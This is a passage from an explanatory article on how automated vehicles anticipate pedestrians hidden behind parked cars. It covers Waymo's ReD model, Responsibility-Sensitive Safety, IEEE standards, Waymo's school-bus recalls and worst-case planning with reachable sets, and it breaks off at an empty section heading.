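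These results support ReD as a model of how attentive people respond in an emergency. Waymo also calls it a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", but the paper tests only whether ReD behaves like the drivers in the data, not whether those drivers were careful. In the hardest Leeds variant, a self-driving car could crash half the time and still beat the benchmark.

### Approach speed and blocked views

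In the published model, ReD's desired speed is its speed at the start of the simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If it starts at 17 mph, slowing to 12 mph would put it more than four standard deviations below its desired speed. The paper describes no reduction in desired speed for streets with a school or with vehicles that could hide a child.

In all three conflicts, the other road user is a vehicle, and the driver never has to infer that someone may be hidden behind an obstacle. Schumann and colleagues say the model needs further work before it can reason about several road users hidden behind objects. They add that looming works only for things straight ahead, so the model would need other visual cues to detect a pedestrian stepping in from the side.

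The surprise mechanism also works better for imminent collisions than for ones that are merely possible. In the braking example, with a collision imminent, surprise took 0.6 s to reach the threshold. Because surprise builds up in proportion to the expected cost, a 1% chance of the same collision would need roughly a hundred times as long, or about a minute, and the car would have passed the van long before then. The driver could still slow down while extending its plan step by step, but only if its belief included a person behind the van.

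ReD could probably acquire that ability. An earlier 2024 model by some of the same researchers dealt with routine driving around occlusions, and ReD keeps its epistemic term. Removing the term made little difference in the three conflicts, but Schumann and colleagues report that the term has a substantial effect where the driver's view is limited. Waymo says that ReD "can model proactive avoidance", showing how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, but the three comparisons with human data do not test that claim.

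As published, ReD takes its starting speed as an input. Neither the paper nor Waymo's announcement explains how Waymo sets that speed when it assesses its own cars. If ReD starts at the speed the car was going when a person emerged, it measures reaction, as NIEON does, and cannot show that the car failed to anticipate the person. To test anticipation, Waymo would have to start ReD farther back and base its desired speed on how fast careful drivers approach the same street at the same time of day. Waymo would also have to decide which assumptions about children to build into ReD, since a model that assumes pedestrians will use the crosswalk is less likely to slow down.

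### The case for the model, and who can check it

Giving both drivers the same speed is useful because any difference in the outcome must then come from how they brake and steer. If their approach also differed, the comparison would mix two skills. ReD is also easier to use on a large scale than NIEON, which needs people to mark when the surprising evidence begins and ends. Waymo says ReD is fully automated and could run on thousands of scenes.

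An earlier Waymo study of the Chandler crashes, which Scanlon and colleagues summarise, did include the approach to each conflict. The software drove up to each scene in its normal way, so slowing down early counted in its favour, and it avoided 82% of the collisions in which it had to respond to someone else's mistake. But the study compared it with the drivers who had actually crashed, some of them impaired, which is a poor human standard. The NIEON model is a good one, but that comparison leaves anticipation out.

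Koopman calls such models useful but argues that they cannot on their own rule out negligent driving. He also doubts that the word "suddenly" adds much to Waymo's account, since a pedestrian coming out from behind an SUV would be expected to appear suddenly. He wrote before ReD came out, but his objection to the Santa Monica comparison applies to any reference driver that is assumed to be travelling at the car's speed.

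Schumann and colleagues released ReD's code and the data from their simulations under terms that allow research, teaching and academic benchmarking but exclude commercial use of the code. A university group could therefore change the desired speed, add a parked van and see what the model does. To repeat Waymo's assessments of its own cars, the group would also need the scenes and starting conditions Waymo used. Waymo's announcement of ReD quotes high praise from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, but he created active inference and so is not a neutral judge.

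### The careful and competent driver in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase as Waymo, requiring the government to write safety principles under which authorised self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

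The phrase has a longer history in British road law, where it covers more than reflexes. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a court deciding whether someone drove carelessly considers the circumstances that a competent and careful driver could be expected to know about. These include a line of stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time, so a driver can fall below the standard before any child appears. The 2024 Act has no specific rule on obstructed views, but if its principles follow the older meaning, a comparison that starts when the child emerges would not be enough to show that a car meets them.

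Scanlon and colleagues note that United Nations rules on automated lane keeping use models with fixed response times to specify how well a system must perform on highways. The rules offer little guidance on hidden pedestrians because they allow these systems only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited.

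## Rules that require caution about unseen people

Engineers and lawmakers can also require caution directly, with a rule that applies wherever someone could be hidden. They must decide what the car should assume about people it cannot see. A car that must always assume the worst can barely move, but if it may assume that nobody will step out, it can pass a row of parked vans at full speed.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

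In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model that defines when a driver is to blame for a collision. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They meant RSS as an alternative to proving safety by mileage, which they estimated would take about thirty billion miles of driving, repeated after every software change. No car can prevent every crash, because another driver may swerve into it, so the aim of RSS is a car that is never to blame for one.

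Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a driver who says "but I couldn't see him" should have been more careful, and they define what careful means. Their definition starts from the exposure time, the moment of emergence, when the car can first see the other road user. From then on, the ordinary RSS rules on safe distances apply. Before then, the car must be ready for the worst that a hidden road user could reasonably do. This worst case depends on what kind of road user could be hidden there and on an assumed maximum speed, v_limit, which is much lower for a child than for a car.

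The paper's first example is a driver leaving a car park for a narrow street where a building blocks the view. If the unseen traffic could be going at any speed, the driver could never safely pull out. If the driver can assume that unseen traffic is going no faster than v_limit, they can creep forward until the visible stretch is long enough to be safe against a car at that speed. If there is then a crash with a car going faster than v_limit, the speeding driver is to blame under RSS.

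Under the 2017 version, a car that hits a pedestrian is to blame unless it had stopped completely, the pedestrian ran into its side while the car was hardly moving sideways, or the pedestrian was moving faster than v_limit (informally, running "super-humanly fast").

Researchers still use the RSS definition of exposure. *OnCue* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios with hidden road users, adds the requirement that the person stay visible for three consecutive frames, and takes the first of these as the exposure time.

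### A child behind a parked car

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* works through a case in which a child runs into the road at 10 km/h from behind a parked car. The self-driving car's front camera first detects the child when the car is 0.3 m short of the child's path. Even at 1 m/s, the car needs more than 0.4 m to stop, so it would have to pass the parked cars at less than 1 m/s, which is below walking pace.

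Mobileye says this would apply even if the car kept 5 m away from the parked cars, because the child would need about 15 m to stop. Its stated assumptions, a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², give a stopping distance of only slightly more than 5 m, but the child would still not stop before reaching the car.

Mobileye calls the resulting behaviour "too defensive" and proposes a looser test with two conditions. First, after the child appears, the car must not speed up, and it must brake until it stops or hits the child. Second, if they collide, the car's average speed between the child's appearance and the collision must be lower than the child's, which means the car must have travelled less far than the child in that time.

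If the child comes into view 1 m from the car's path, running at 10 km/h, the child reaches the path 0.36 s later, before a car with a half-second reaction time has begun to brake. The car therefore meets the condition only if it was already going slower than 10 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would cover 3 m in that time. If the child comes into view 3 m from the path, the car has time to brake a little at 7 m/s², and the highest acceptable speed rises to about 14 km/h.

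Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, likewise concluded that RSS may require a car to drive slower than 10 km/h near a blocked view, before any pedestrian appears. So although Mobileye's test starts when the child emerges, a car usually cannot pass it by reacting quickly and must already have anticipated the child.

In the Santa Monica collision, the Waymo car was moving and hit the girl with its front, so under the 2017 rule it was to blame unless she was running faster than v_limit. It probably fails Mobileye's looser test too, because by the earlier estimate it travelled 3.6 m while braking, plus some distance before its brakes took hold, whereas the girl probably ran only about 3 m from the edge of the SUV to the car's right headlight.

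In a 2018 revision of the RSS paper, however, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that assuming the worst about every hidden place leads to "over defensive, non natural driving", and they allow a car to assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step into its path. Under that version, the Waymo car would probably not be responsible if it braked properly once the girl appeared. Graubohm and colleagues found the published explanations of RSS seemingly contradictory on this point. They also objected that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not disclose the assumptions behind their criteria or how they judge the remaining risk.

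The revision contains a similar allowance for traffic on fast roads. A car may assume that the vehicle in front is not hiding a stopped one, because a driver about to hit a stopped vehicle would already be braking. If the driver in front swerves around the stopped vehicle at the last moment, the following car may crash into it with nobody clearly responsible. The paper proves that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the RSS rules, but some road users, such as a child chasing a ball, do not follow them.

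### Who decides what is foreseeable

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers safety models of this kind. It lists the minimum set of actions that developers must assume other road users might take. In its overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Developers therefore do not have to plan for everything that is physically possible, but they cannot ignore a behaviour merely because it is rare.

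One of the standard's scenarios is an intersection where a tree, building, bend, hill or another vehicle hides other road users. The car must assume that these road users could accelerate, brake or change direction up to certain limits. The overview has no separate scenario for a child coming out between parked cars in the middle of a block, though IEEE describes the standard's scenarios as building blocks for more complex ones.

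The limits appear only as symbols. A companion review of 30 technical documents shows how much choice this leaves. It lists an average of 1.5 m/s for pedestrians at one crosswalk, a maximum of 4.0 m/s for people jogging in a laboratory, and 12.4 m/s for a runner, about the top speed of a world-class sprinter. Someone 2 m from the car's path would reach it in 1.3 s at 1.5 m/s and in 0.5 s at 4.0 m/s. A car with a half-second reaction time would have 0.8 s to brake for the slower person and no time to brake for the faster one.

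After the standard, IEEE (2024) published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find suitable values. Much of the choice therefore still rests with the developer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted companies to settle the RSS parameters in discussion with regulators. According to IEEE's overview, the only assumptions of this sort in regulations by 2022 concerned braking. German rules, for example, allow a self-driving car to assume that a vehicle in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s².

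Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone which collisions a car does not have to avoid. A human driver has to defend one choice of speed after a crash, whereas a developer chooses for a whole fleet. The researchers point to the German "principle of trust", which lets drivers expect other people to obey traffic law. The principle covers only adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement, so drivers cannot use it to justify trusting a child to stay on the pavement.

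### The duty to stop for a school bus

American lawmakers have decided for drivers how to act around stopped school buses. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, for instance, requires drivers who approach a stopped school bus showing its stop signals to stop and wait. The bus can hide children crossing the road on their way to or from it. Drivers must wait whether or not they can see a child, so they don't have to estimate how likely it is that one is there.

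A self-driving car can obey this rule without inferring anything about hidden children if it recognises the bus and its signals. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to obey it. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a media report about a driverless Waymo car that came upon a school bus letting students off. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus close to the students and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

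The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one of them, Claims Journal reports, the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had suspended operations at the times the Austin district requested and whether it planned a recall. The district said Waymo had refused to stop operating near schools, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

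On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles whose software could cause them to pass a stopped school bus, which "increases risk of crash with a pedestrian", according to the recall record *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo had already finished installing the remedy, a software update, on 17 November. When it announced the recall, the company also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

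Software was not the only weak point. On 12 January 2026, a person's mistake led a driverless Waymo car in Austin to pass a school bus that was picking up students. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car correctly stopped for the bus and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

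On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Its filing cites "a large number of reported incidents" and says that most of those NHTSA identified in the earlier investigation happened after the 17 November update. NHTSA will assess whether the update was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports the statement about citations.

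Both statements could be true. The later incidents may have clustered between November and March, and Waymo may since have fixed the problem. But a car gets a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act, and schools close for much of the summer. NHTSA's figures are also incomplete. Most incidents came after the update, so it did not end the problem, but the rate could still have fallen if the later period was longer or the cars met more buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow outsiders to calculate a rate.

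### Why a car should act on warnings that are mostly false

A parked van has no flashing lights to show when a child may be about to cross, so the car has to weigh the chance of a child against the cost of slowing down. Let p be the probability that someone is about to step into the car's path, H the harm that slowing down would avoid if they did, and C the cost of slowing down. The car should slow down when

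p·H > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C/H. If the harm avoided is 100,000 times as great as the cost of a short delay, slowing down is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 100,000.

This is why a warning system can be useful even if nearly all its warnings are false. Suppose someone is about to step out at 1 in 10,000 parked vehicles, and a system detects 90% of these cases but gives a false alarm at 1% of the other vehicles. Over a million parked vehicles, the results would be as follows:

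| | Someone about to step out | Nobody about to step out |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 9,999 |
| No warning | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 warnings (about 0.9%) are true. Real cases are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false warnings than true ones.

If each warning delays the car by two seconds, roughly the time it loses by covering 30 m at 20 km/h instead of 30 km/h, the delay per true warning is 224 seconds, including the delay from all the false ones. That delay of less than four minutes is worth accepting to have the car already moving slowly when a child runs out.

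The system also causes much less delay than slowing down for every parked vehicle, which would add about 5.6 hours for each real case. When the system gives no warning, the remaining probability of a real case is about 1 in 99,000, and slowing down would add 55 hours per real case. At the ratio of 100,000 assumed above, slowing down without a warning would almost exactly break even.

The result depends on how often people actually step out, which is hard to know. If real cases were a hundred times rarer, there would be about six hours of delay for each true warning instead of four minutes. That might still be worth it to prevent a serious injury, but by a much smaller margin. Graubohm and colleagues note that nobody can quantify the remaining risk without data on how often pedestrians enter the lane from hidden areas.

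### Blocked traffic

An obvious objection to such rules is that cautious cars would slow traffic. Graubohm and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where oncoming traffic forced a self-driving car to pass just 32.5 cm from three parked recreational vehicles. They calculated a speed limit low enough for the car to stop for a pedestrian stepping out from behind any of them, under certain assumptions.

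| Assumptions about hidden pedestrians | Lowest speed limit | Average speed while passing | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Pedestrian at 1.6 m/s, 1 s reaction, braking at 6.5 m/s² | 0.46 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extreme values, such as a sprinting pedestrian and black ice | 0.0064 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

Even under the moderate assumptions, the car slowed to less than walking pace at each vehicle, which Graubohm and colleagues judged would probably disrupt traffic unacceptably. Slowing this much would still not have made the street completely safe, because children can run much faster than 1.6 m/s.

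This is a strong argument against treating every gap as though someone were about to step out of it, but the expected-harm rule's threshold lets a car keep its speed where the chance of that is low enough and slow down where children are likely. C also includes the delay to other drivers. If five cars are following and each loses two seconds at every warning, the total delay per true warning rises from four minutes to about 22, which is still modest.

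The simulated street was also deliberately difficult. Graubohm and colleagues point out that driving farther from parked vehicles reduces the need to slow down, and that a roof-mounted sensor can see over a car with a low bonnet. Where drivers have no room to move over, a city could change the street, for example by removing parking spaces near a school.

### Rear-end crashes

A driver following a self-driving car may not expect it to brake for someone neither of them can see, and may hit the car. Under RSS, the driver behind would generally be at fault for following too closely, but people could still be injured, so C should include the risk of a rear-end crash.

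The size of that risk depends on how hard the car brakes. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h over 20 m takes a deceleration of just under 1 m/s². United Nations rules on automated lane keeping class braking as an emergency manoeuvre only above 5 m/s². If the car waits until the child appears, it may have to brake at 7 m/s², which gives the driver behind much less time to react. Slowing early can therefore make rear-end crashes less likely when someone does step out.

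The objection is stronger when a warning comes late. If the car is only a few metres from the van, it has to brake hard to lose much speed, and a planner that braked hard at every warning would be a hazard. On a busy road, a warning with a 1% chance of being true may not justify hard braking, though it would still justify easing off the accelerator.

### Assumptions that excuse the car

A company could also choose assumptions that make its cars look blameless. If it set v_limit for pedestrians at 5 km/h, then under the 2017 version of RSS its cars would never be at fault for hitting a running child. According to Graubohm and colleagues, European Union rules from 2022 use that speed for pedestrians in collision-avoidance tests, although even young children can run twice as fast.

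The same EU rules require a self-driving car to avoid a crossing pedestrian only if the pedestrian enters its path with at least a certain time left before impact. This minimum time rises with the car's speed, so a faster car is not required to avoid some collisions that a slower one must. The rules also require a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who comes out from a hidden area. Graubohm and colleagues think this is sometimes physically impossible because the pedestrian may appear too close to the car.

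Written assumptions can at least be challenged. A regulator can ask a company for its v_limit, the highest speed it assumes a pedestrian will move, and compare it with measurements of how fast children run. Nobody can inspect what a human driver assumed about a parked van. IEEE's definition of "reasonably foreseeable" could also count against a company as well as for it. If records show that children run into the road near schools at a measurable rate, a developer who assumes that they never do has not followed the standard.

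Regulators could also keep blame separate from planning. A child who runs out without looking may be at fault under RSS, but the injury is just as serious, and H in the expected-harm rule does not depend on who is at fault.

A company could still understate p, the chance that someone steps out, or exaggerate C, the burden of slowing down, to justify driving faster. Outsiders could check its estimates of p against how often people actually stepped out, but no measurement can settle how much delay is acceptable to protect a child. Legislators decided that publicly when they passed the school-bus law, while companies still largely decide it for parked vans.

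## Planning for the worst case with reachable sets

Once a developer has chosen limits for how fast hidden people and vehicles could move, a planner can check a path against every movement within those limits. It does this using reachable sets, which contain every position a road user could occupy by a given time. If the car stays outside these sets, no movement within the limits can cause a collision. This check does not require estimating which movement is likely or whether anyone is there.

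Researchers first calculated reachable sets for vehicles that the car had already detected. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, extended them to vehicles the car could not see. They argued that most planners follow their intended path until they detect a notable risk, by which time a collision may be inevitable. Their own planner follows its intended path only while it can prove that the path is safe.

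### How the planner checks a path

The planner first works out the visible area. It traces lines outwards from the sensor until each one meets an obstacle or reaches the sensor's maximum range, which was 50 m in the simulations. It treats everything beyond the ends of these lines as hidden.

The planner then places phantoms, hypothetical road users that it treats as real, along the edge of the visible area. Phantoms at the edge are enough, because anyone farther back has to cross the edge before reaching the car. In the 2018 version, every phantom is a vehicle, and the planner puts one wherever the edge crosses a lane that leads to the car's path. Because a hidden vehicle's exact state is unknown, the planner gives each phantom a range of positions, headings and speeds, with speeds from zero to 10% above the speed limit. The planner ignores lanes without right of way and traffic approaching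 from behind. It also ignores extreme speeding, because under RSS the car would not be to blame for a resulting crash.

Next, the planner computes each phantom's reachable set. After t seconds, a vehicle that starts at speed v and can accelerate by at most a in any direction will be inside a circle of radius ½·a·t², centred v·t ahead of its starting point. The planner combines the circles for all possible starting states and removes any area a vehicle could not reach along its lane. It does this for short time intervals rather than single moments, so that it cannot miss a collision between two moments.

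A candidate plan consists of 0.1 s of normal driving followed by a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. On an ordinary stretch of road, the safe state is a full stop. At a junction, stopping in another lane would not be safe, so the plan must end before that lane or beyond it. If the plan touches none of the reachable sets, the car drives the first 0.1 s and the planner repeats the calculation. If the planner finds no such plan, the car carries out the manoeuvre that passed the check one step earlier. A car that starts out safe therefore always has a verified way to stay safe.

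### A phantom pedestrian beside a parked van

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, added phantom pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles. A phantom pedestrian may already be moving in any direction at any speed up to a limit v_p. After t seconds, the pedestrian's body could touch anything within a distance of

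R(t) = r + v_p·t

from the starting point, where r is the body's radius. With the default values of 0.25 m for r and 2 m/s for v_p, the set reaches 2.25 m after one second and 4.25 m after two. A pedestrian whom the car can see standing still gets a much smaller set. At the default maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², that person can move only half a metre in the first second.

Suppose the car passes a parked van with a gap g between its side and the corner of the van, where the phantom stands. If the car has a reaction time t and brakes at a, it needs t + v/a seconds to stop from speed v. It comes to rest before the phantom can reach it if

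r + v_p·(t + v/a) ≤ g

which gives v ≤ a·((g − r)/v_p − t). The table shows the result for a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the values used earlier for a hard emergency stop.

| Gap between car and van | Highest speed, phantom at 2 m/s | Highest speed, phantom at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 1.5 m | 3 km/h | cannot pass |
| 2 m | 9 km/h | cannot pass |
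| 2.5 m | 16 km/h | 2 km/h |
| 3 m | 22 km/h | 5 km/h |

A car approaching at 30 km/h that will pass with a 2 m gap has to start slowing about 12 m before the corner. It needs 9.1 m and 1.7 s to stop, and in that time the phantom's reachable set grows to 3.6 m and covers the last 3 m of road before the corner. The car slows down with nobody in sight, so this is anticipation. Once the sensors show that the space behind the van is empty, the car removes the phantom at the corner and can speed up again.

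The top row shows the problem with the method, because drivers often pass parked vehicles with about a metre to spare. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car hit the girl near its right headlight, on the side away from the SUV. She had probably run about 3 m from the edge of the SUV, and about 2 m of that must have been across the front of the car, so the gap between the two vehicles was only about a metre. A planner with these settings would have found no speed at which it could pass the queue with a gap that small. Even a reaction time of 0.1 s would allow only 7 km/h with a 1 m gap.

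### Tests at junctions and on the road

Orzechowski and colleagues tested their planner in three simulated scenes based on real German junctions. In the first, the car had to join a main road at a T-junction where a container hid the traffic from one side until about 2 m before the merge. A planner that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed for 2.1 s, then braked as hard as it could when it detected a vehicle coming, but too late to guarantee avoiding a collision. The planner that also considered phantom vehicles, which might be hidden from view, slowed down before the real vehicle appeared and stopped to let it pass. With no vehicle there, it would have slowed from 9 m/s (32 km/h) to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h) before it could see far enough to go.

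The other two scenes showed some of the method's drawbacks. At a crossroads where a house blocked the view, the car slowed down significantly although no one was coming. In the third scene, a passing vehicle blocked the view, and the car slowed even more, although it had seen part of the hidden lane moments earlier. In all three scenes, the planner used its emergency manoeuvre even when there was no other traffic. Orzechowski and colleagues wrote that a better planner would slow down sooner and rarely need this manoeuvre.

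Koschi and Althoff tested their version on public roads in March 2019. A BMW test car drove a 17 km route in and around Munich four times. Over 29,818 planning steps, the software predicted the movements of 211,863 phantoms, or about seven per step, as well as those of detected road users. Predicting two seconds ahead took an average of about 10 ms per step, which was fast enough for real driving. The planner found a safe path in all but a few situations.

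This was a weaker test of hidden road users than it seems from those numbers. The researchers gave the software a rectangular field of view, 100 m by 60 m, in which nothing blocked the sensors, so the phantoms stood at the edge of that rectangle and never behind a parked van. The planner also ran only afterwards, on the recorded data, because the authorities had not yet approved it for driving. Another BMW did act on the checks in a separate car-park trial at 2 m/s, but it stopped for a pedestrian who was visible.

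### Remembering which areas were empty

A planner that looks only at the current scene has to assume that a fast car could emerge from any hidden stretch of lane. A person who has been watching the street can rule out some of these cars. If 20 m of lane is out of sight but both ends have been in view for four seconds, a car travelling steadily at more than 5 m/s would have come out by now, so anything still hidden there must be moving slowly or standing still.

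Wang, Burger and Stiller, in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, calculate where hidden vehicles could be. They divide the hidden stretch of road into small cells, each covering a narrow range of positions and speeds. At every step, each cell grows to include everywhere a vehicle in it could have reached, given limits on acceleration and braking. The program then splits and merges cells to keep their number manageable, and deletes any cell that overlaps road the car can now see is empty. If one end of the hidden stretch lies outside the car's view, the program assumes that new vehicles can enter there at any speed up to the limit.

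As a check, the researchers placed 1,000 simulated vehicles in the hidden areas and let them accelerate and brake at random. The remaining cells always covered the vehicles still out of sight. In two comparisons where the car approached at 10 m/s, it braked less and kept a higher speed than with the 2018 planner, because nearly all the cells had disappeared after about 3.5 s at a merge and about 2.5 s at a crossroads. Both scenes had only a small obstruction. Wang, Burger and Stiller say that memory gives no advantage over the worst-case assumption at the corner of a building, where the lane continues out of view.

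In real traffic the benefit also varies. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) measures it in eight scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The paper samples possible positions of hidden road users, traces each one back in time, and discards it if the road user would have had to cross space the car had seen was empty. Looking back over 20 frames instead of one removed 18% of the candidates on average, but between 5% and 35% depending on the scene. The reduction was slightly larger for pedestrians (22%) than for vehicles (18%), because pedestrians move slowly and could have come from fewer places, while a vehicle could have driven in along a lane that was hidden the whole time.

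Others have extended the idea. *Foresee the Unseen*, by Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues, tracks hidden obstacles of any shape and orientation, such as a cyclist behind a large vehicle. *Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) lets vehicles share which areas they have observed, so that one car's view can cover another's blind spot. *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) adds tracking to a planner that estimates the risk from phantom road users instead of ruling out every collision.

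### Counting on what the car will see later

Reachable sets are also overly cautious because they treat all of a phantom's possible futures as though they would happen together. A hidden vehicle might drive out quickly or stay where it is, but it cannot do both, and the self-driving car will see which one happens before it has to commit to a plan.

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models the problem as a pursuit game in which a hidden road user tries to hit the car and the car tries to escape. At first the road user can see the car, but the car cannot see the road user. Once the road user comes into view, the car can respond to its every move. The road user wins only if it gets so close before the car sees it that the car can no longer escape.

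This gives a test with two sets. The forward hidden set H(t) contains every position the pursuer could have reached by time t without coming into view. The danger zone D(t) contains every position from which the pursuer could force a collision even after the car had seen it. A plan is safe if, at every time t,

H(t) ∩ D(t) = ∅

meaning that the two sets never overlap. The car can shrink H by moving to where it sees more, and it can shrink D by slowing down. The planner can therefore choose a path partly for the view it gives, which is what the "active perception" in the title refers to.

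Zhang and Fisac compared this with a planner that avoids the whole reachable set, in three scenes in the CARLA simulator:

| Scene | Planner avoiding the whole reachable set | Game-theoretic planner |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the top of a hill at 30 m/s | Slower approach | Faster approach, still able to stop for an obstacle beyond the top |
| T-junction partly hidden by parked trucks | Always stopped before the junction and stayed there | Drove through when the hidden vehicle was far enough away, otherwise stopped and let it pass |
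| Overtaking a truck on a two-way road | Stayed behind the truck | Dropped back for a better view and pulled out, then completed or abandoned the overtaking |

The overtaking car anticipated possible oncoming traffic through its path as well as its speed. It dropped back and moved sideways before any oncoming vehicle was visible, and it kept the option of returning behind the truck.

The faster progress depends on the car being able to brake or accelerate hard when a hidden road user appears. The simulated car could brake at up to 8 m/s², and at the junction its best escape was always to brake or accelerate as hard as possible. Such a car will slow down unnecessarily less often, but it will brake harder when someone does appear, which is worse for any driver following closely. The planner also relied on the simulator for the exact positions of all visible vehicles. It plays the game against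 only one hidden road user at a time and has to avoid the whole reachable set of any others, so much of the old caution would return on a street lined with parked cars.

### Giving up the guarantee for speed

In *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2023) use reachable sets to measure risk rather than rule it out. They assume that a phantom vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in a hidden stretch of lane, travelling at any constant speed up to a maximum. They then use a short formula to calculate how many of these combinations of position and speed could bring the vehicle to each point on the road ahead. The planner turns the result into a speed limit for that point. Because the calculation uses a formula instead of thousands of sampled phantoms, it takes less than 5 ms however much of the scene is hidden.

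The car took 1.48 times as long to cross an intersection as a car that ignored hidden road users, and its average collision rate was lower by a factor of up to 6.1. It could still collide, so this is a different kind of safety claim from the one Orzechowski and colleagues made.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* also accepts some risk, and includes a direct comparison with a reachable-set planner. Wang and colleagues first simulate many approaches to a junction to estimate Ψ, the probability of getting through the next ten seconds without a collision, at each position and speed. The developer chooses a tolerable risk ε, such as 5%. The controller then allows only accelerations that satisfy

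dΨ/dt ≥ −α·(Ψ − (1 − ε))

where α is a positive constant. If the car is safer than required, it may let Ψ fall gradually, but if Ψ drops below 1 − ε, the car has to do something that raises it, usually braking.

In the CARLA simulator, pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck at random times. Across five combinations of starting distance and speed, with 50 runs each, the probabilistic controller avoided a collision in 98% to 100% of runs and took 11 to 27 s. The reachable-set planner avoided a collision in only 82% to 94% of runs and took 28 to 42 s. A cruder controller, which braked whenever it estimated any risk, was as safe as the probabilistic one but took up to 55 s.

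Surprisingly, the planner built to guarantee safety was both slower and less safe than the probabilistic controller. The pedestrians did not break its assumptions, since they walked at 1 m/s, exactly the assumed limit. Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to an inaccurate model of the car's own movement. The planner's guarantee of stopping in time applied to a simplified car, and the simulated car behaved differently. A better model might have prevented those collisions, so they are stronger evidence against this version of the planner than against reachable sets in general. The probabilistic controller also had an advantage it would not have on a real street, because the timing of pedestrians' appearances in the test followed the same distribution as in the simulations it used to estimate the risk.

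### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

The same reasoning can produce test cases. Tan and colleagues' measurements of memory came from the first stage of their method. The second stage starts with the hidden vehicles that the history check did not rule out. For each one, a program looks for a legal path that would hit the self-driving car if the car kept to its current plan. It then looks for the car's best response, scoring progress and comfort and ruling out collisions wherever possible. It selects the hidden vehicle for which the car's best response scores lowest, then repeats the search against the car's new plan.

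Including the car's response matters because a vehicle that would hit the car if it held its course may be easy to avoid. In six of the eight scenes, the program found a hidden vehicle on a collision course that the car could avoid. The car's score in those scenes fell from 100 to between 85 and 96. The program found no such vehicle in the other two, though Tan and colleagues point out that a limited search cannot prove that none exists.

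The method, as described, does not require the car to wait until the hidden vehicle emerges before responding. A collision may therefore count as avoidable because the car began responding to a vehicle it could not yet have seen. To use these cases on a real driving system, a tester would have to keep the vehicle hidden from the system until it emerges. Some of the six might then be avoidable only if the car had already slowed down. Those would be the most useful tests of anticipation, because a car could not pass them by reacting quickly.

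### What can break the guarantee

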